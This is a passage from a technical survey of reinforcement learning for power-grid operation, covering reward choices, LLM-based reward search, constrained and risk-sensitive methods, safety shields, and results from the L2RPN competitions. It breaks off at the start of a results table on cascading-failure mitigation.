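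Other choices mattered more than the reward. Restricting the original agent's observations to line loadings increased completion from 78.6% to 92.8%. Raising its activation threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased completion to 92.6%.

This comparison has two limits. All six rewards used the same training settings, even though their sizes differ by a factor of hundreds, and settings that suit one may not suit another. Training also stopped after 100,000 interactions, when the agent with the maximum-loading reward still seemed to be improving against the opponent.

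### When a simple survival reward wins

*Learning to Run Power Networks* also compared six rewards on the 14-substation grid and found a much larger effect, but it used a different kind of agent, which searches through possible futures in the simulator before it acts, as AlphaZero does. Each episode lasted four weeks (8,064 steps), and the researchers averaged the best result from each of four training runs.

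| Reward | Steps survived | Share of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step survived, 0 for failure | 7,937 | 98.4% |
| Exponential | about 7,485 | 92.8% |
| Energy efficiency | 6,705 | 83.1% |
| Four-part sum | 4,484 | 55.6% |

Agents trained with the four-part sum kept the grid running for the shortest time, even though that reward covers more of what operators care about than any other in the table, including operating costs and distance from the standard topology. The efficiency result may be too low, because those runs were slow and did not reach the planned 40 million training steps. Survival time also varied less across episodes with the survival reward, with a standard deviation of 515 steps, compared with 1,323 for the exponential reward.

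Such a sparse reward can work here because the agent's search simulates blackouts before it chooses an action, so it does not have to wait for a real one to learn which choices are dangerous. A PPO agent does not run this search. Even so, for PPO agents trained and tested without an opponent in the survey, the survival reward was neither better nor clearly worse than the line margins. The survival reward is therefore a sensible first choice when the only aim is to keep the grid running.

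However, a survival reward gives the same amount for a step whether the agent switched one line or paid for hundreds of megawatts of redispatch. Agents that can change generation therefore need some measure of cost, either in the reward or outside it.

### Letting a language model search for the reward

*Beyond Scripted Search*, published in September 2026, hands the design of the reward to an AI agent built on a language model, MiniMax-M2.7. This agent doesn't run the grid. It writes reward functions as computer code, and a separate program trains a new grid controller on each one. The search repeats four steps:

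1. The language model reads the code of the task, the results of every earlier reward function, and its own notes. The results include error messages and a training curve for each part of the reward.
2. It writes a batch of new reward functions and records the idea behind each.
3. The separate program trains a controller from scratch on each function and calculates its L2RPN score.
4. The search accepts a round only if its best function beats the best one so far. After 20 rounds in a row without success, it tells the model to try a different kind of design for up to five rounds.

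The language model cannot run or edit the scoring program. This guards against one form of optimizing for the wrong goal, because large rewards do not count in a reward function's favor unless the controller's score also rises.

The grid task again used 14 substations, with 273 actions including switching lines, reconfiguring substations, redispatch and limiting renewable output. A score of 0 equals the do-nothing baseline, 80 equals a reference run that finishes safely, 100 is an idealised run with minimal losses, and −100 is an immediate blackout. The search covered 128 reward functions at about 11 minutes each, or roughly a day of computing if run one after another.

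The new method scored about 2.9 times as high as the average of five other automated search methods (192.8% higher). Scores cannot exceed 100, so that average was at most about 34. Controllers trained on the new method's best reward completed the most four-week scenarios. Those trained on rewards from one of the other methods completed a few, and those from the remaining four completed none.

On the power grid, the study compared the search only with other search methods and the do-nothing baseline, not with a human-written reward such as line margins or the exponential, so the results don't show that it beats human designers there. The study cites earlier work in which rewards written by language models matched or surpassed hand-written ones, but on robotic tasks. A direct test on the grid would involve training controllers on the survey's six rewards with the same actions and amount of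 practice.

The scores are also somewhat inflated because the search picked the best of 128 functions by their results on the same 16 scenarios used for the reported scores. Some of the winner's lead may be luck that would not recur on new scenarios. All the search methods had this advantage, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single score. The search also trained every candidate with the same random seed, although PPO results can vary a good deal between seeds.

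The choice of reward mattered far more in the automated search than in the survey, probably because the set-ups differed. The survey's agents had rules that told them when to act and reconnected lines for them, so the reward only had to guide their choice of action once a line was close to its limit. The controllers in the automated search had no such rules and could not simulate actions in advance. They also trained for only 10,240 steps, about a tenth as many as in the survey and little more than one full episode. With so little practice, a controller needs useful feedback at every step. The study concludes that a good grid reward has to turn survival into a continuous signal based on how much spare capacity the lines have.

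In traffic-signal control, where the reward already reflected delays at every step, the new method did no better than competing methods. On the grid, the search lost most of its gain when the researchers removed the rounds that try new kinds of design, and also when they replaced the whole framework with a standard coding agent given the same language model and number of attempts.

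## Can failure be handled outside the reward?

Designers can set a limit on failures separately from the reward, or check each action before it reaches the grid. Either way, they don't have to decide how many reward points to deduct for a blackout. But a limit usually holds only on average, and a check is only as reliable as the simulator and forecasts it uses.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

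A constrained MDP adds a second number to each step, a cost, which measures harm separately from the reward. The task is to find the policy π that

maximises R(π) while keeping C(π) ≤ d.

R(π) is the expected return, C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is a limit the designer chooses. Suppose a blackout costs 1 and every other step costs 0. A blackout ends the episode, so the total cost is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of a blackout. Setting d to 0.001 therefore allows at most one blackout per 1,000 episodes, on average. An operator can judge whether that rate is acceptable without knowing the reward.

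This interpretation fails if the cost is discounted, as in the standard definition Jin uses. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that was certain to black out the grid after one day would satisfy a limit of 0.06.

Many algorithms solve the problem by turning the limit back into a penalty. They combine the two quantities in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

Suppose that for each policy we choose the nonnegative multiplier λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, C(π) − d is positive, and raising λ makes L as low as we like. If the policy stays within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals R(π). The policy with the highest minimized L therefore has the highest R(π) of any policy within the limit.

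For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent only has to maximise the expected sum of

r − λc.

This is an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. The difference from a fixed penalty is that training adjusts its size. After each round of learning, the program updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks while it stays below.

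The earlier device with two power levels shows the process at work. Full power has an expected gain of 10 and a cost of 9, reduced power has a gain of 4 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 5. Let η be 0.1 and start with λ = 0:

| Round | λ | Full power: 10 − 9λ | Reduced power: 4 − λ | Choice | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | Full | 9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 3.6 | Full | 9 | 0.8 |
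| 3 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | Reduced | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 3.6 | Full | 9 | 0.8 |

From the second round on, the agent alternates between the two levels. Its average cost is 5 and its average gain is 7, which match those of the best policy found earlier. But a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets one that either breaks the limit or gives up gain unnecessarily.

A smaller η reduces the swings in λ but slows learning. Bui, Das and colleagues (2024) therefore warn in *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* that Lagrangian methods need careful tuning. Constrained policy optimization is an alternative that solves a constrained problem at each update. It has stronger theoretical guarantees but takes more computation.

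### What a limit on the average permits

A limit on the average still allows occasional disasters, as in the model checkers' multi-objective queries. If the limit is an average of 10 overloads per episode, a policy can meet it by causing none in 99 out of 100 episodes and 1,000 in the remaining one.

Jin distinguishes four kinds of limit, according to whether they apply to a total or to every moment and whether they hold on average or with certainty. The table lists Jin's examples of where each might suit a power system.

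| Limit applies to | On average | With certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Total over time | Heating of lines, battery wear | Stability of the grid over a whole run |
| Every moment | Voltage, electric vehicle charging | Frequency, restoring supply after a blackout |

The limits in the right-hand column are safer but harder to compute, and they can make a policy very cautious.

A strict limit on the average also gives some protection against large breaches. By Markov's inequality, if a cost is never negative and averages 10, it can reach 1,000 in at most 1% of episodes. To guarantee that this happens in no more than one episode in 10,000, the designer would have to lower the average to 0.1, which might rule out many harmless overloads.

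The agent can exceed the limit during training, because the penalty λ rises only after it has done so. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a live grid the agent would cause blackouts while λ was still being adjusted.

### How constrained agents have performed

The clearest success is in *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks. In one task, an agent schedules 54 generators on a 118-bus grid, making a decision every half hour for a day. Its reward is the negative of the operating cost. Overloaded lines and shortages of reserve capacity are measured separately from the reward and from each other, and each has its own adjustable penalty. The researchers compared standard PPO with a Lagrangian version, using five random seeds.

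| Agent | Operating cost per day | Reserve shortfalls | Overloads, normal test | Overloads, line limits cut by 15% | Overloads, demand up 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58 million | 7% | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| Lagrangian PPO | £3.50 million | 0% | 6% | 16% | 9% |

The constrained agent was much safer but cost more than twice as much to run. Keeping every generator on would have cost £4.34 million, while a simple rule that starts the cheapest generators first and ignores line limits cost £2.89 million. A limit learned under one set of conditions also may not hold under another. In the stress tests, cutting the lines' capacity by 15% raised the constrained agent's overload rate from 6% to 16%.

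Results on Grid2Op were far worse. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini and colleagues defined two constraints with grid operators' needs in mind:

- **Lost load and islanding:** a cost of 1 when generation falls short of demand, and another 1 when part of the grid splits off.
- **Line overloads:** a cost of 1 for each overloaded line and each line that the protections have disconnected, added up over the episode.

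Marchesini and colleagues trained Lagrangian PPO under each constraint on the 14-substation grid, with only 50 possible actions. Neither agent learned to control the grid, and both often exceeded their limits. The constrained agents even had more severe overloads than the unconstrained ones. The researchers suspect that the constraints made it harder for the agents to learn anything useful.

The choice of limits may be part of the reason. The main text sets the limit for lost load and islanding to 0, but the appendix gives 0 for overloads and 50 for lost load and islanding. A limit of 0 is hard to train with because the average cost can never be below it. The multiplier can then rise but not fall, so the penalty may eventually outweigh the reward. A limit of 50 on lost load and islanding would have no effect, because the episode ends at the first violation, when the cost is at most 2.

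The two benchmarks also pose very different problems. An episode lasts 48 steps in the generator-scheduling task and about 8,000 in *RL2Grid*, where one bad switching decision can end the episode. The poor result is therefore evidence against this algorithm on this task, rather than against constraints in general.

*RL2Grid* covers only standard algorithms. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) combines a constrained algorithm with a language model that filters or corrects the examples the agent learns from. It reports that the combination improved both the reward and compliance with safety limits in tests that included a 36-bus grid.

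### Acting only when a line nears its limit

A much simpler rule worked better in *RL2Grid*. The program did nothing while every line was below 95% of its limit. With this rule, unconstrained PPO kept the 14-substation grid running for 99% of the episode, up from 74%.

This rule is an activation threshold. According to van der Sar and colleagues, it began as a warning flag in one of the two winning entries of the 2019 competition, and every later competition solution they describe has adopted it. Below the threshold, some programs restore the grid's original topology instead of doing nothing.

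The threshold prevents an untrained agent from damaging a healthy grid and focuses training on the moments when a decision matters. The time between the agent's decisions now varies, so the problem becomes a semi-Markov decision process.

An activation threshold prevents the agent from acting while the grid looks healthy, but it guarantees nothing about what happens once the threshold is crossed. It can also delay preventive action. A grid with every line loaded to 80% of capacity may violate N-1 security, but an agent with a 95% threshold can't act until a line reaches 95%.

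Even some agents designed around N-1 security wait in this way. The rule-based agent in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) does nothing below its threshold. Above it, the agent simulates each action and discards those that would put the grid at risk. For each remaining action, it simulates the loss of one line at a time and finds the highest resulting loading. It then picks the action with the lowest maximum.

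### Checking an action before it reaches the grid

Once an agent is active, a separate program can test its choice in a simulator. A typical check has four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, or ranks several from best to worst.
2. The simulator predicts the grid's next state under that action, using a forecast of demand and generation.
3. The program compares the highest predicted line loading with a limit.
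4. If the prediction is below the limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program tries the next action or falls back on a rule.

The agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) becomes active when a line passes 90% of its limit. It goes through its ranked actions in order and takes the first one predicted to bring every line below 90%. If there is none, it does nothing. So if a line is at 105% and the best action would bring it down to 93%, the agent rejects that action and the line stays overloaded. A greedy fallback, which takes whichever action gives the lowest loading, would remove the overload.

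The winners of the 2021 competition used a longer series of fallbacks. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the winning program tried a sequence of topology actions if a single one was not enough, and then tried redispatch. If the grid was still about to fail, the program simulated disconnecting lines. It also raised an alarm when it could not resolve an overload.

The limit in the check determines how much simulation error the grid can tolerate. With a limit of 98%, the real flow can exceed the prediction by only about 2% before the line is overloaded. With a limit of 90%, the margin is 11%. *HUGO* (2024), an agent that can switch to a whole new topology, accepts one only if its predicted loading is below 85%, which leaves a margin of almost 18%. A larger margin protects against worse forecasts but also rules out more safe actions. No such margin covers a sudden line failure missing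 from the forecast.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a check of this kind on the 14-substation grid. The agents could do nothing or disconnect a line. If the simulator predicted a loading above 98%, the program blocked the action and did nothing instead. The 20 stress tests began with a line already out, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours.

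| Agent | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a check | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| PPO with a check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with a check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The check tripled survival time, but peak loading still averaged 114%, above the limit of 98%. The check can veto actions that would make things worse, but if the outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded. The third agent used a high-level policy to choose topology goals. The check vetoed its actions only once every four episodes, so its advantage over the second agent probably came from proposing better actions.

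On a larger grid, all four versions that Malik compared survived the full 200 steps, including the one with neither a check nor a two-level policy. Peak loading was 88% for that version and 87% for the complete system. This test therefore provides no evidence that the check prevents blackouts on larger grids. The paper's numbers may also be unreliable, because it describes the larger grid inconsistently and still contains an instruction to replace its figures.

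### What a shield can guarantee

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds one from formal rules about what must always or never happen. The shield works with any learning algorithm, because it depends only on the agent's inputs and outputs, the safety rules and a model of the environment. That model must be good enough to show which actions are unsafe.

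A classical shield of this type guarantees that a system starting in a safe state never reaches a bad one, provided the model is correct. "Safe" here means that the system can avoid failure indefinitely, so the shield never lets the agent enter a state from which failure is unavoidable. A check that looks only one step ahead gives no such guarantee, because it may approve an action that keeps every line below its limit now but leaves no way to handle the evening peak.

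Failure is almost always possible on a grid, since lightning can strike at any time. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a classical shield may then block most actions, because it rejects any that could lead to failure, however unlikely. Engineers have responded with shields that tolerate a small increase in risk at each step, but these increases add up. If a shield allows an extra 0.1% chance of a blackout at every five-minute step, the risk over a day can reach 25%.

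Heck and colleagues proved that, in general, no shield can keep the total risk below a limit without ever interfering with an agent that already does so. To adapt their argument to a power grid, suppose a storm takes out a line in either the north or the south, with equal probability. In both cases, the agent can pay for redispatch, which is safe, or use a free topology action with a 2% risk of a blackout. The operator accepts a total risk of 1%.

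An agent that uses the free action only in the north or only in the south has a total risk of 1%, and one that uses it in both places has a risk of 2%. When the storm hits the north, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the south. A shield that permits the free action in both places can let the risk exceed the limit, but one that blocks it in either place interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

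The designer therefore has to choose, for example by permitting the free action only in the north. Heck and colleagues' method starts with a cautious shield and gradually permits more actions while keeping the total risk below the limit. In their experiments, it allowed significantly more actions than other safe shields. However, it can need a large set of recorded situations, and it requires an MDP with known probabilities, which would be very hard to build for a national grid.

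### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

With a risk-sensitive objective, the agent optimises a measure that gives rare disasters more weight than an average does. The most common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at a level of 95% is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The related value at risk (VaR) is the loss that 95% of cases do not exceed.

Suppose that policy A loses €12,000 every week. Policy B loses €5,000 in 99 weeks out of 100 and €505,000 in the other.

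| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | €12,000 | €10,000 |
| VaR at 95% | €12,000 | €5,000 |
| CVaR at 95% | €12,000 | €105,000 |

In the worst five of 100 weeks under policy B, one loss is €505,000 and four are €5,000, so the average is €105,000. An agent that minimised the average loss or VaR would choose policy B, while one that minimised CVaR would choose policy A.

The exact formula matters when losses come in a few distinct sizes, as blackout losses might. *Preventive Energy Management for Distribution Systems Under Uncertain Events* (2024) defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR. Under policy B, every week meets that condition, so this formula gives €10,000 and hides the disaster. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version that avoids the problem:

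CVaR = VaR + E[max(loss − VaR, 0)] / (1 − α).

With α = 0.95, this gives 5,000 + (0.01 × 500,000)/0.05 = €105,000. In that study, the loss is a price multiplied by the power consumers did not receive. The risk measure guides several agents, each of which runs a small local grid. The designer still has to set a price for lost supply, but no longer has to inflate it to give rare events enough weight.

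A constrained MDP can also limit CVaR instead of the average, so that the limit applies to the worst cases. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that this usually breaks the linear structure that the classic methods rely on. For example, if an agent picks policy A or B with equal probability, its average loss is €11,000, halfway between the two policies' averages. Its CVaR is €61,300, which is higher than the €58,500 halfway between their CVaRs.

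Learning about rare outcomes also takes more data. At a level of 95%, only 50 of every 1,000 training episodes fall in the worst 5%, and if blackouts are rarer than one in 1,000, those 50 may not include any. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) extends the approach to systems that run indefinitely by measuring the worst costs of an operating period once the system has reached a steady state.

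Another way to discourage risk is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected return, but this can make an agent reject an improvement that has no downside. Suppose a policy earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so with a weight of 0.1 on the variance it scores 2.5. If the good outcome rises to 20, the mean is 10 and the variance is 100, so the score falls to 0, even though no outcome has become worse. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-Averse Optimization of Total Rewards in Markovian Models Using Deviation Measures*, found that counting only deviations below the mean does not solve this problem. Their simplest solution is to penalize only outcomes below a fixed threshold, so that an agent that has passed the threshold has no reason to avoid further gains.

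### Checking the trained network

After training, engineers can use reachability analysis to calculate every output the agent's neural network could produce for a range of inputs, instead of testing it on individual examples. If none of these outputs is unsafe, the network is safe for the entire range.

The method goes through the network layer by layer. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and, in the most common design, replaces any negative result with 0. Suppose a neuron computes 10ρ − 10 from a line loading ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. The result lies between −2 and 2, so the analysis splits the range at ρ = 1. The output is 0 for loadings up to 1 and between 0 and 2 for higher loadings. If the agent disconnects 5% of the load per unit of output, it can disconnect at most 10%. Each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 30 such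 neurons could produce over a billion cases.

Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, used this method on an agent that defends a grid against cyberattacks by deciding when to disconnect consumers or generators. In one simulated attack on a 39-bus grid, conventional protection shut down all generation after 2.5 seconds, too late to prevent damage to customers' equipment. The agent cut generation by 15% after 1.1 seconds and brought the frequency back into its safe range.

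The formal check was less successful. Maiti and Dey had trained the agent to keep the frequency between 59.5 and 60.5 hertz, but the analysis found inputs for which it would fail to. They then checked the wider range of 58 to 62 hertz, beyond which customers' equipment suffers damage, and found no violations. But a grid near the bottom of that range is already in serious trouble, since the conventional protections in their model disconnect 25% of the load at 58.3 hertz.

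It is also unclear how the analysis establishes anything about frequency. The published algorithm calculates which protective actions the network could output, but their effect on frequency depends on the grid's response, which the algorithm does not model. A complete proof would have to follow the agent and the grid together, step by step, for every disturbance the operator wants to cover. Maiti and Dey trained their agent on only one type of attack at a time, and they acknowledge that it may respond less well to several at once.

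## How much longer do learned controllers keep simulated grids running?

On simulated grids with 14 substations, the best learned controllers keep the power on for 97% to 99% of a four-week episode, while a controller that never acts lasts 10% to 21% of it. But a program that simulates every action and takes the best one, without any learning, completed every test episode on one such grid. On grids with 36 or 118 substations, standard learning algorithms keep the power on for at most about eight days on average, even with help from fixed rules.

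### Survival, completion and the competition score

Most experiments report the share of steps survived and the share of episodes completed, which can differ a good deal. The original PPO agent in van der Sar and colleagues' comparison of rewards completed 78.6% of its four-week episodes and survived 87.3% of the steps. The 21.4% of episodes that failed, which an operator would care about most, account for the other 8.7 points of survival, so they lasted on average about 41% of the four weeks, or 11 days.

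Neither measure includes the cost of keeping the grid running. The L2RPN score does, because it counts energy losses, changes to generation and the demand lost in a blackout. On a grid that supplies 250 MW and loses 2% of it, about 0.4 MWh is lost in a normal five-minute step, while a blackout step leaves 21 MWh of demand unmet. The blackout step is about 50 times as expensive, even if all energy has the same price.

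Doing nothing scores 0 and finishing safely scores 80, so only the last 20 points depend on running the grid efficiently. Because the scale starts from the do-nothing baseline, the same survival time can earn different scores. Suppose demand is constant, losses are negligible, and the score rises evenly between 0 and 80. If the baseline fails halfway through a scenario and the agent fails three-quarters of the way through, the agent has halved the lost demand and scores 40. In an easier scenario, where the baseline fails 70% of the way through, an agent that also fails at the three-quarters point scores only 13.

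Some papers report the average reward instead, but readers can't use it to compare agents from different papers because nearly every team defines its own reward.

### The competition record

The L2RPN competitions moved to larger grids and added new difficulties, as the history compiled by van der Sar and colleagues shows.

| Competition | Substations | New difficulties | Winning approach |
|---|---|---|---|
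| 2019 | 14 | A month of operation with topology actions only | Two winners: one learned from easy to hard settings, the other first imitated an expert and then simulated its best-ranked actions |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance, about 65,000 actions | A learned policy for substations, with a fixed rule for reconnecting lines |
| Later in 2020 | 36 and 118 | Line attacks on the smaller grid, 30% renewable energy on the larger | A neural network that shortlisted actions, and a simulation that chose among them |
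| 2021 | 36 | Alarms for the human operator | A network apparently taken from the previous winner, with rules and simulated fallbacks |
| 2022 | 118 | 40% wind and solar power, batteries | Tree search with a neural network, and an optimiser for generation |
| 2023 | 118 | A repeat of 2022 | PPO for topology and an optimiser for generation |

From the second competition of 2020 onwards, every winner combined a learned policy with fixed rules and simulated its actions before taking them. This makes it hard to tell from the rankings how much the learning contributed.

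The runners-up are more informative because several did not use a learned policy. In 2020, an expert system that simulated a fixed list of 200 topology actions came second on the 118-substation grid. In 2021, the second-placed team's program ran the grid by simulating 208 actions whenever there was danger and choosing the one with the lowest maximum line loading. It used a neural network only to help decide when to raise an alarm.

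In 2022, the agents in second and third place had no learned policy. The second-placed agent searched through 314 topology actions and used OptimCVXPY, a program that adjusts generation by convex optimisation. Its designers had also tried reinforcement learning but could not get better results with it. The third-placed agent used a simpler method. Its designers picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random and combined them with redispatch, and at each step the agent took whichever action reduced the maximum loading most. It never reconfigured a substation, although the contests were set up largely to explore topology actions.

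Learned agents took the top two places when the competition was repeated in 2023. Both used PPO for topology, but they also used OptimCVXPY for generation and had trained on examples chosen by simulation. The winner's designers collected its examples with three search programs. One searched for the best action when a line was overloaded, another for the best response to an attack on a line, and the third for actions to take before an attack to reduce its effect.

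### Learning against greedy simulation

A greedy agent uses the simplest kind of search. When a line passes the activation threshold, the agent simulates every available action one five-minute step ahead and takes the one that gives the lowest maximum line loading. It has no memory and does not plan any further ahead.

Van der Sar and colleagues compared such an agent with PPO on the 14-substation grid. Both agents used the same actions, activation threshold and rule for reconnecting lines. The researchers also built a "Rainbow" agent, which combined the best setting from each experiment. The version for the grid without an opponent observed only line loadings and waited to act until a line reached 99% of its limit. It also returned substations to their original layout when the grid was safe.

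| Controller | Episodes completed, no opponent | Steps survived, no opponent | Steps survived, with opponent | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 20.9% | 1.9% | Under 0.1 ms |
| Original PPO | 78.6% | 87.3% | 5.7% | 2 ms |
| Rainbow PPO | 94.0% | 96.9% | 8.6% | 3–4 ms |
| Greedy simulation | 100% | 100% | 9.0% | About 370 ms |

On the grid without an opponent, the original PPO agent survives four times as long as the do-nothing baseline. But neither learned agent beats the greedy agent. Against the opponent, the Rainbow agent comes within half a percentage point of the greedy agent, although the grid fails under both after about two and a half days. That Rainbow agent also had five times as much training as the original agent, which reached 6.0% with the same amount.

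Combining the best settings worked less well than the table suggests. On the grid without an opponent, four of the six versions with one improvement removed completed more episodes than the full Rainbow agent. The best of these, at 97.8%, used the original, larger set of observations, even though observing only line loadings had been one of the most successful changes when tested separately.

PPO's advantage is that it decides almost 190 times as fast as the greedy agent, because it doesn't have to simulate anything except the occasional reconnection. This has little practical value on this grid, where a step lasts five minutes and the greedy agent needs about a third of a second. The same software runs both the greedy agent's simulations and the test, which gives that agent an advantage an operator could not count on.

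### Looking further ahead

The controller in *Learning to Run Power Networks* looks further ahead than the greedy agent. When a line passes 98% of its limit, the controller builds a tree of possible futures, using up to 250 simulations per decision. The researchers tested it on another version of the 14-substation grid, where doing nothing kept the grid running only half as long as in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues.

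| Controller | Share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning | 1.1% |
| Do nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO, redispatch only | 20.7% |
| PPO, topology only | 40.3% |
| PPO, trained first on examples from search | 51.2% |
| Rainbow PPO | 91.8% |
| Tree search, original reward | 92.8% |
| Tree search, survival reward | 98.4% |

When tree search used the same kind of reward as the 2022 winner, it was only one point better than Rainbow PPO. The rest of its gain came from the simpler reward. The biggest jump in the table, from 51% to 92%, is between the agents without the survey's supporting rules and the first agent that had them.

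The figures in the last three rows are somewhat optimistic because they average each training run's best result. A run that fluctuates will have some lucky peaks, and an operator would have to choose a version of the controller before knowing how it would perform. It is also unclear whether the figures come from held-out or training scenarios. The text describes holding out a tenth of the 1,004 scenarios, but a caption refers to 101 "training" scenarios, which is about the number held out.

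The study has no greedy baseline, so it doesn't show that looking many steps ahead is better than looking one step ahead. The greedy agent's perfect record comes from an easier version of the grid, so it may not carry over to this one.

Tree search also needed far more training, about 40 million steps compared with about 100,000 for Rainbow PPO. The true gap may be smaller, because van der Sar and colleagues count only the steps on which the agent is active, a small part of each episode.

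### Results on larger grids

Performance drops sharply on larger grids. Marchesini and colleagues trained standard algorithms on grids of three sizes, with month-long episodes and 50 topology actions they had selected by simulation. The table gives the share of the month that PPO kept the grid running, alone and with each of two rules. The idle rule is an activation threshold of 95%. The recovery rule adds to this threshold by restoring the original topology, one substation at a time, when the grid is safe.

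| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, line attacks | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, no attacks | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, line attacks and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The rules helped even though the agents that used them had less practice, because checking the rules took up part of the 48 hours allowed for every run. On the three larger grids, PPO survived 2.5 to 7 times as long with the recovery rule. Restoring the original topology mattered more there than on the small grid, where doing so below the threshold was slightly worse than doing nothing.

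The main results do not include a do-nothing or greedy baseline, so they cannot show how much of the 29% on the 36-substation grid is due to learning. The learned actions would have nearly doubled the time to a blackout if the do-nothing baseline survived 15% of the month, but added almost nothing if it survived 28%.

Redispatch agents, which change generation instead of topology, also did poorly. PPO survived 17% of the month on the small grid and between 8% and 25% on the larger ones. On each of the larger grids, it still outlasted PPO's unaided topology agent, perhaps because the redispatch agent has one setting per generator to learn instead of a list of unrelated switching actions. Two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, never survived more than 8% of the month.

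More specialised agents have done better on these grids by adding search. On the 36-substation grid with line attacks, one team had trained its agent to copy a greedy program. Van der Sar and colleagues report that a later version learned from a program that also simulated the loss of a line after each action, which raised the L2RPN score from 46.9 to 49.1. That is well above the score for doing nothing but far below the 80 points for finishing safely. The same team then created *HUGO*, which keeps a list of whole-grid topologies that have proved safe and searches them greedily when a line nears its limit. On the 118-substation grid, this increased average survival from 1,160 steps to 1,436, or from about four days to five.

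### A small grid without expert rules

The agents described so far depend on rules that determine when they act. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues wanted to do without such expert knowledge, so their PPO agents have no activation threshold and do not simulate actions in advance. A filter removes actions that the simulator would reject as illegal, but the agents can otherwise act at any time, including when the grid is healthy. The study is therefore a cleaner test of the learned policy, although on a grid with only five substations.

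The researchers used 20 week-long scenarios and kept two difficult ones out of training. For each scenario, they measured how many training steps an agent needed before it completed the week and did so again in every later evaluation. An agent that never met this standard was scored at the maximum of 6 million steps. The do-nothing baseline completed three of the 20 scenarios.

They compared three ways of describing the grid to the agent: a plain list of measurements, a graph of substations whose shape changes with the topology, and a fixed graph with a node for every generator, consumer, line and connection point. They trained each version with and without an opponent, and tested them all without one.

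| Description of the grid | Trained without opponent | Trained with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| List of measurements | 1.3–1.9 million | 0.6–0.7 million |
| Graph of substations | 0.8 million | 0.1 million |
| Graph of all elements | 1.5–1.6 million | 0.1 million |

The figures are averages for the two scenarios kept out of training, and both graph versions improved on those about as quickly as on the training scenarios. Learning alone can therefore produce a controller that handles weeks it wasn't trained on, at least on a very small grid.

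The averages don't show how unreliable training can be. With the graph of all elements and no opponent, the average of 1.6 million steps has a standard deviation of about 2.5 million over five runs. Four runs succeeding after about half a million steps and a fifth never succeeding would produce these numbers. With the opponent, the standard deviation is about 40,000 steps, so all five runs must have succeeded.

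Here, training against an opponent improved agents' performance on a grid without attacks, but in the experiments by van der Sar and colleagues it made them much worse. The difference may be due to how hard the attacks were to survive. On the 14-substation grid, attacks ended nearly every episode within a few days, so the agent had little chance to learn how to run the grid well.

### Cascading failures in several stages

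In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025) built their own simulator for disasters that strike several times. For example, an earthquake might break a line, causing other lines to overload and disconnect. The grid settles into a new state, and then an aftershock breaks another line.

Each of these stages is one step for the agent, and an episode has at most three. The agent's action is to set the output of every generator as a fraction of its capacity. Lost lines may split the grid into islands, separate parts that each have to survive on their own. The simulator compares generation with demand in each island and drops any island that fails the check from later stages. The reward has four parts:

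- **Generation cost:** a deduction proportional to the cost of running the generators in the surviving islands.
- **Lost load:** a deduction of 2,000 multiplied by the share of the original demand that is in failed islands.
- **Convergence:** a bonus of 1,000 if the flow equations have a solution in at least half of the remaining islands.
- **Win:** a bonus of 2,000 × (share of demand still supplied)^1.7 if the grid meets the conditions for a win.

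If the grid loses a fifth of its demand in the final stage of a winning episode, the win bonus falls from 2,000 to about 1,370 points and the agent loses another 400 points for the lost load. A win can therefore include a partial blackout, which Grid2Op would count as game over. This means the win rates below are not comparable with Grid2Op survival rates.

Meng and colleagues trained agents on a 14-bus grid with 5 generators and a 118-bus grid with 54. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for actions that take continuous values. After 300 training episodes, they tested each agent on 1,000 more and compared it with three non-learning strategies.

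| Strategy | Wins, 14 buses | Wins, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|
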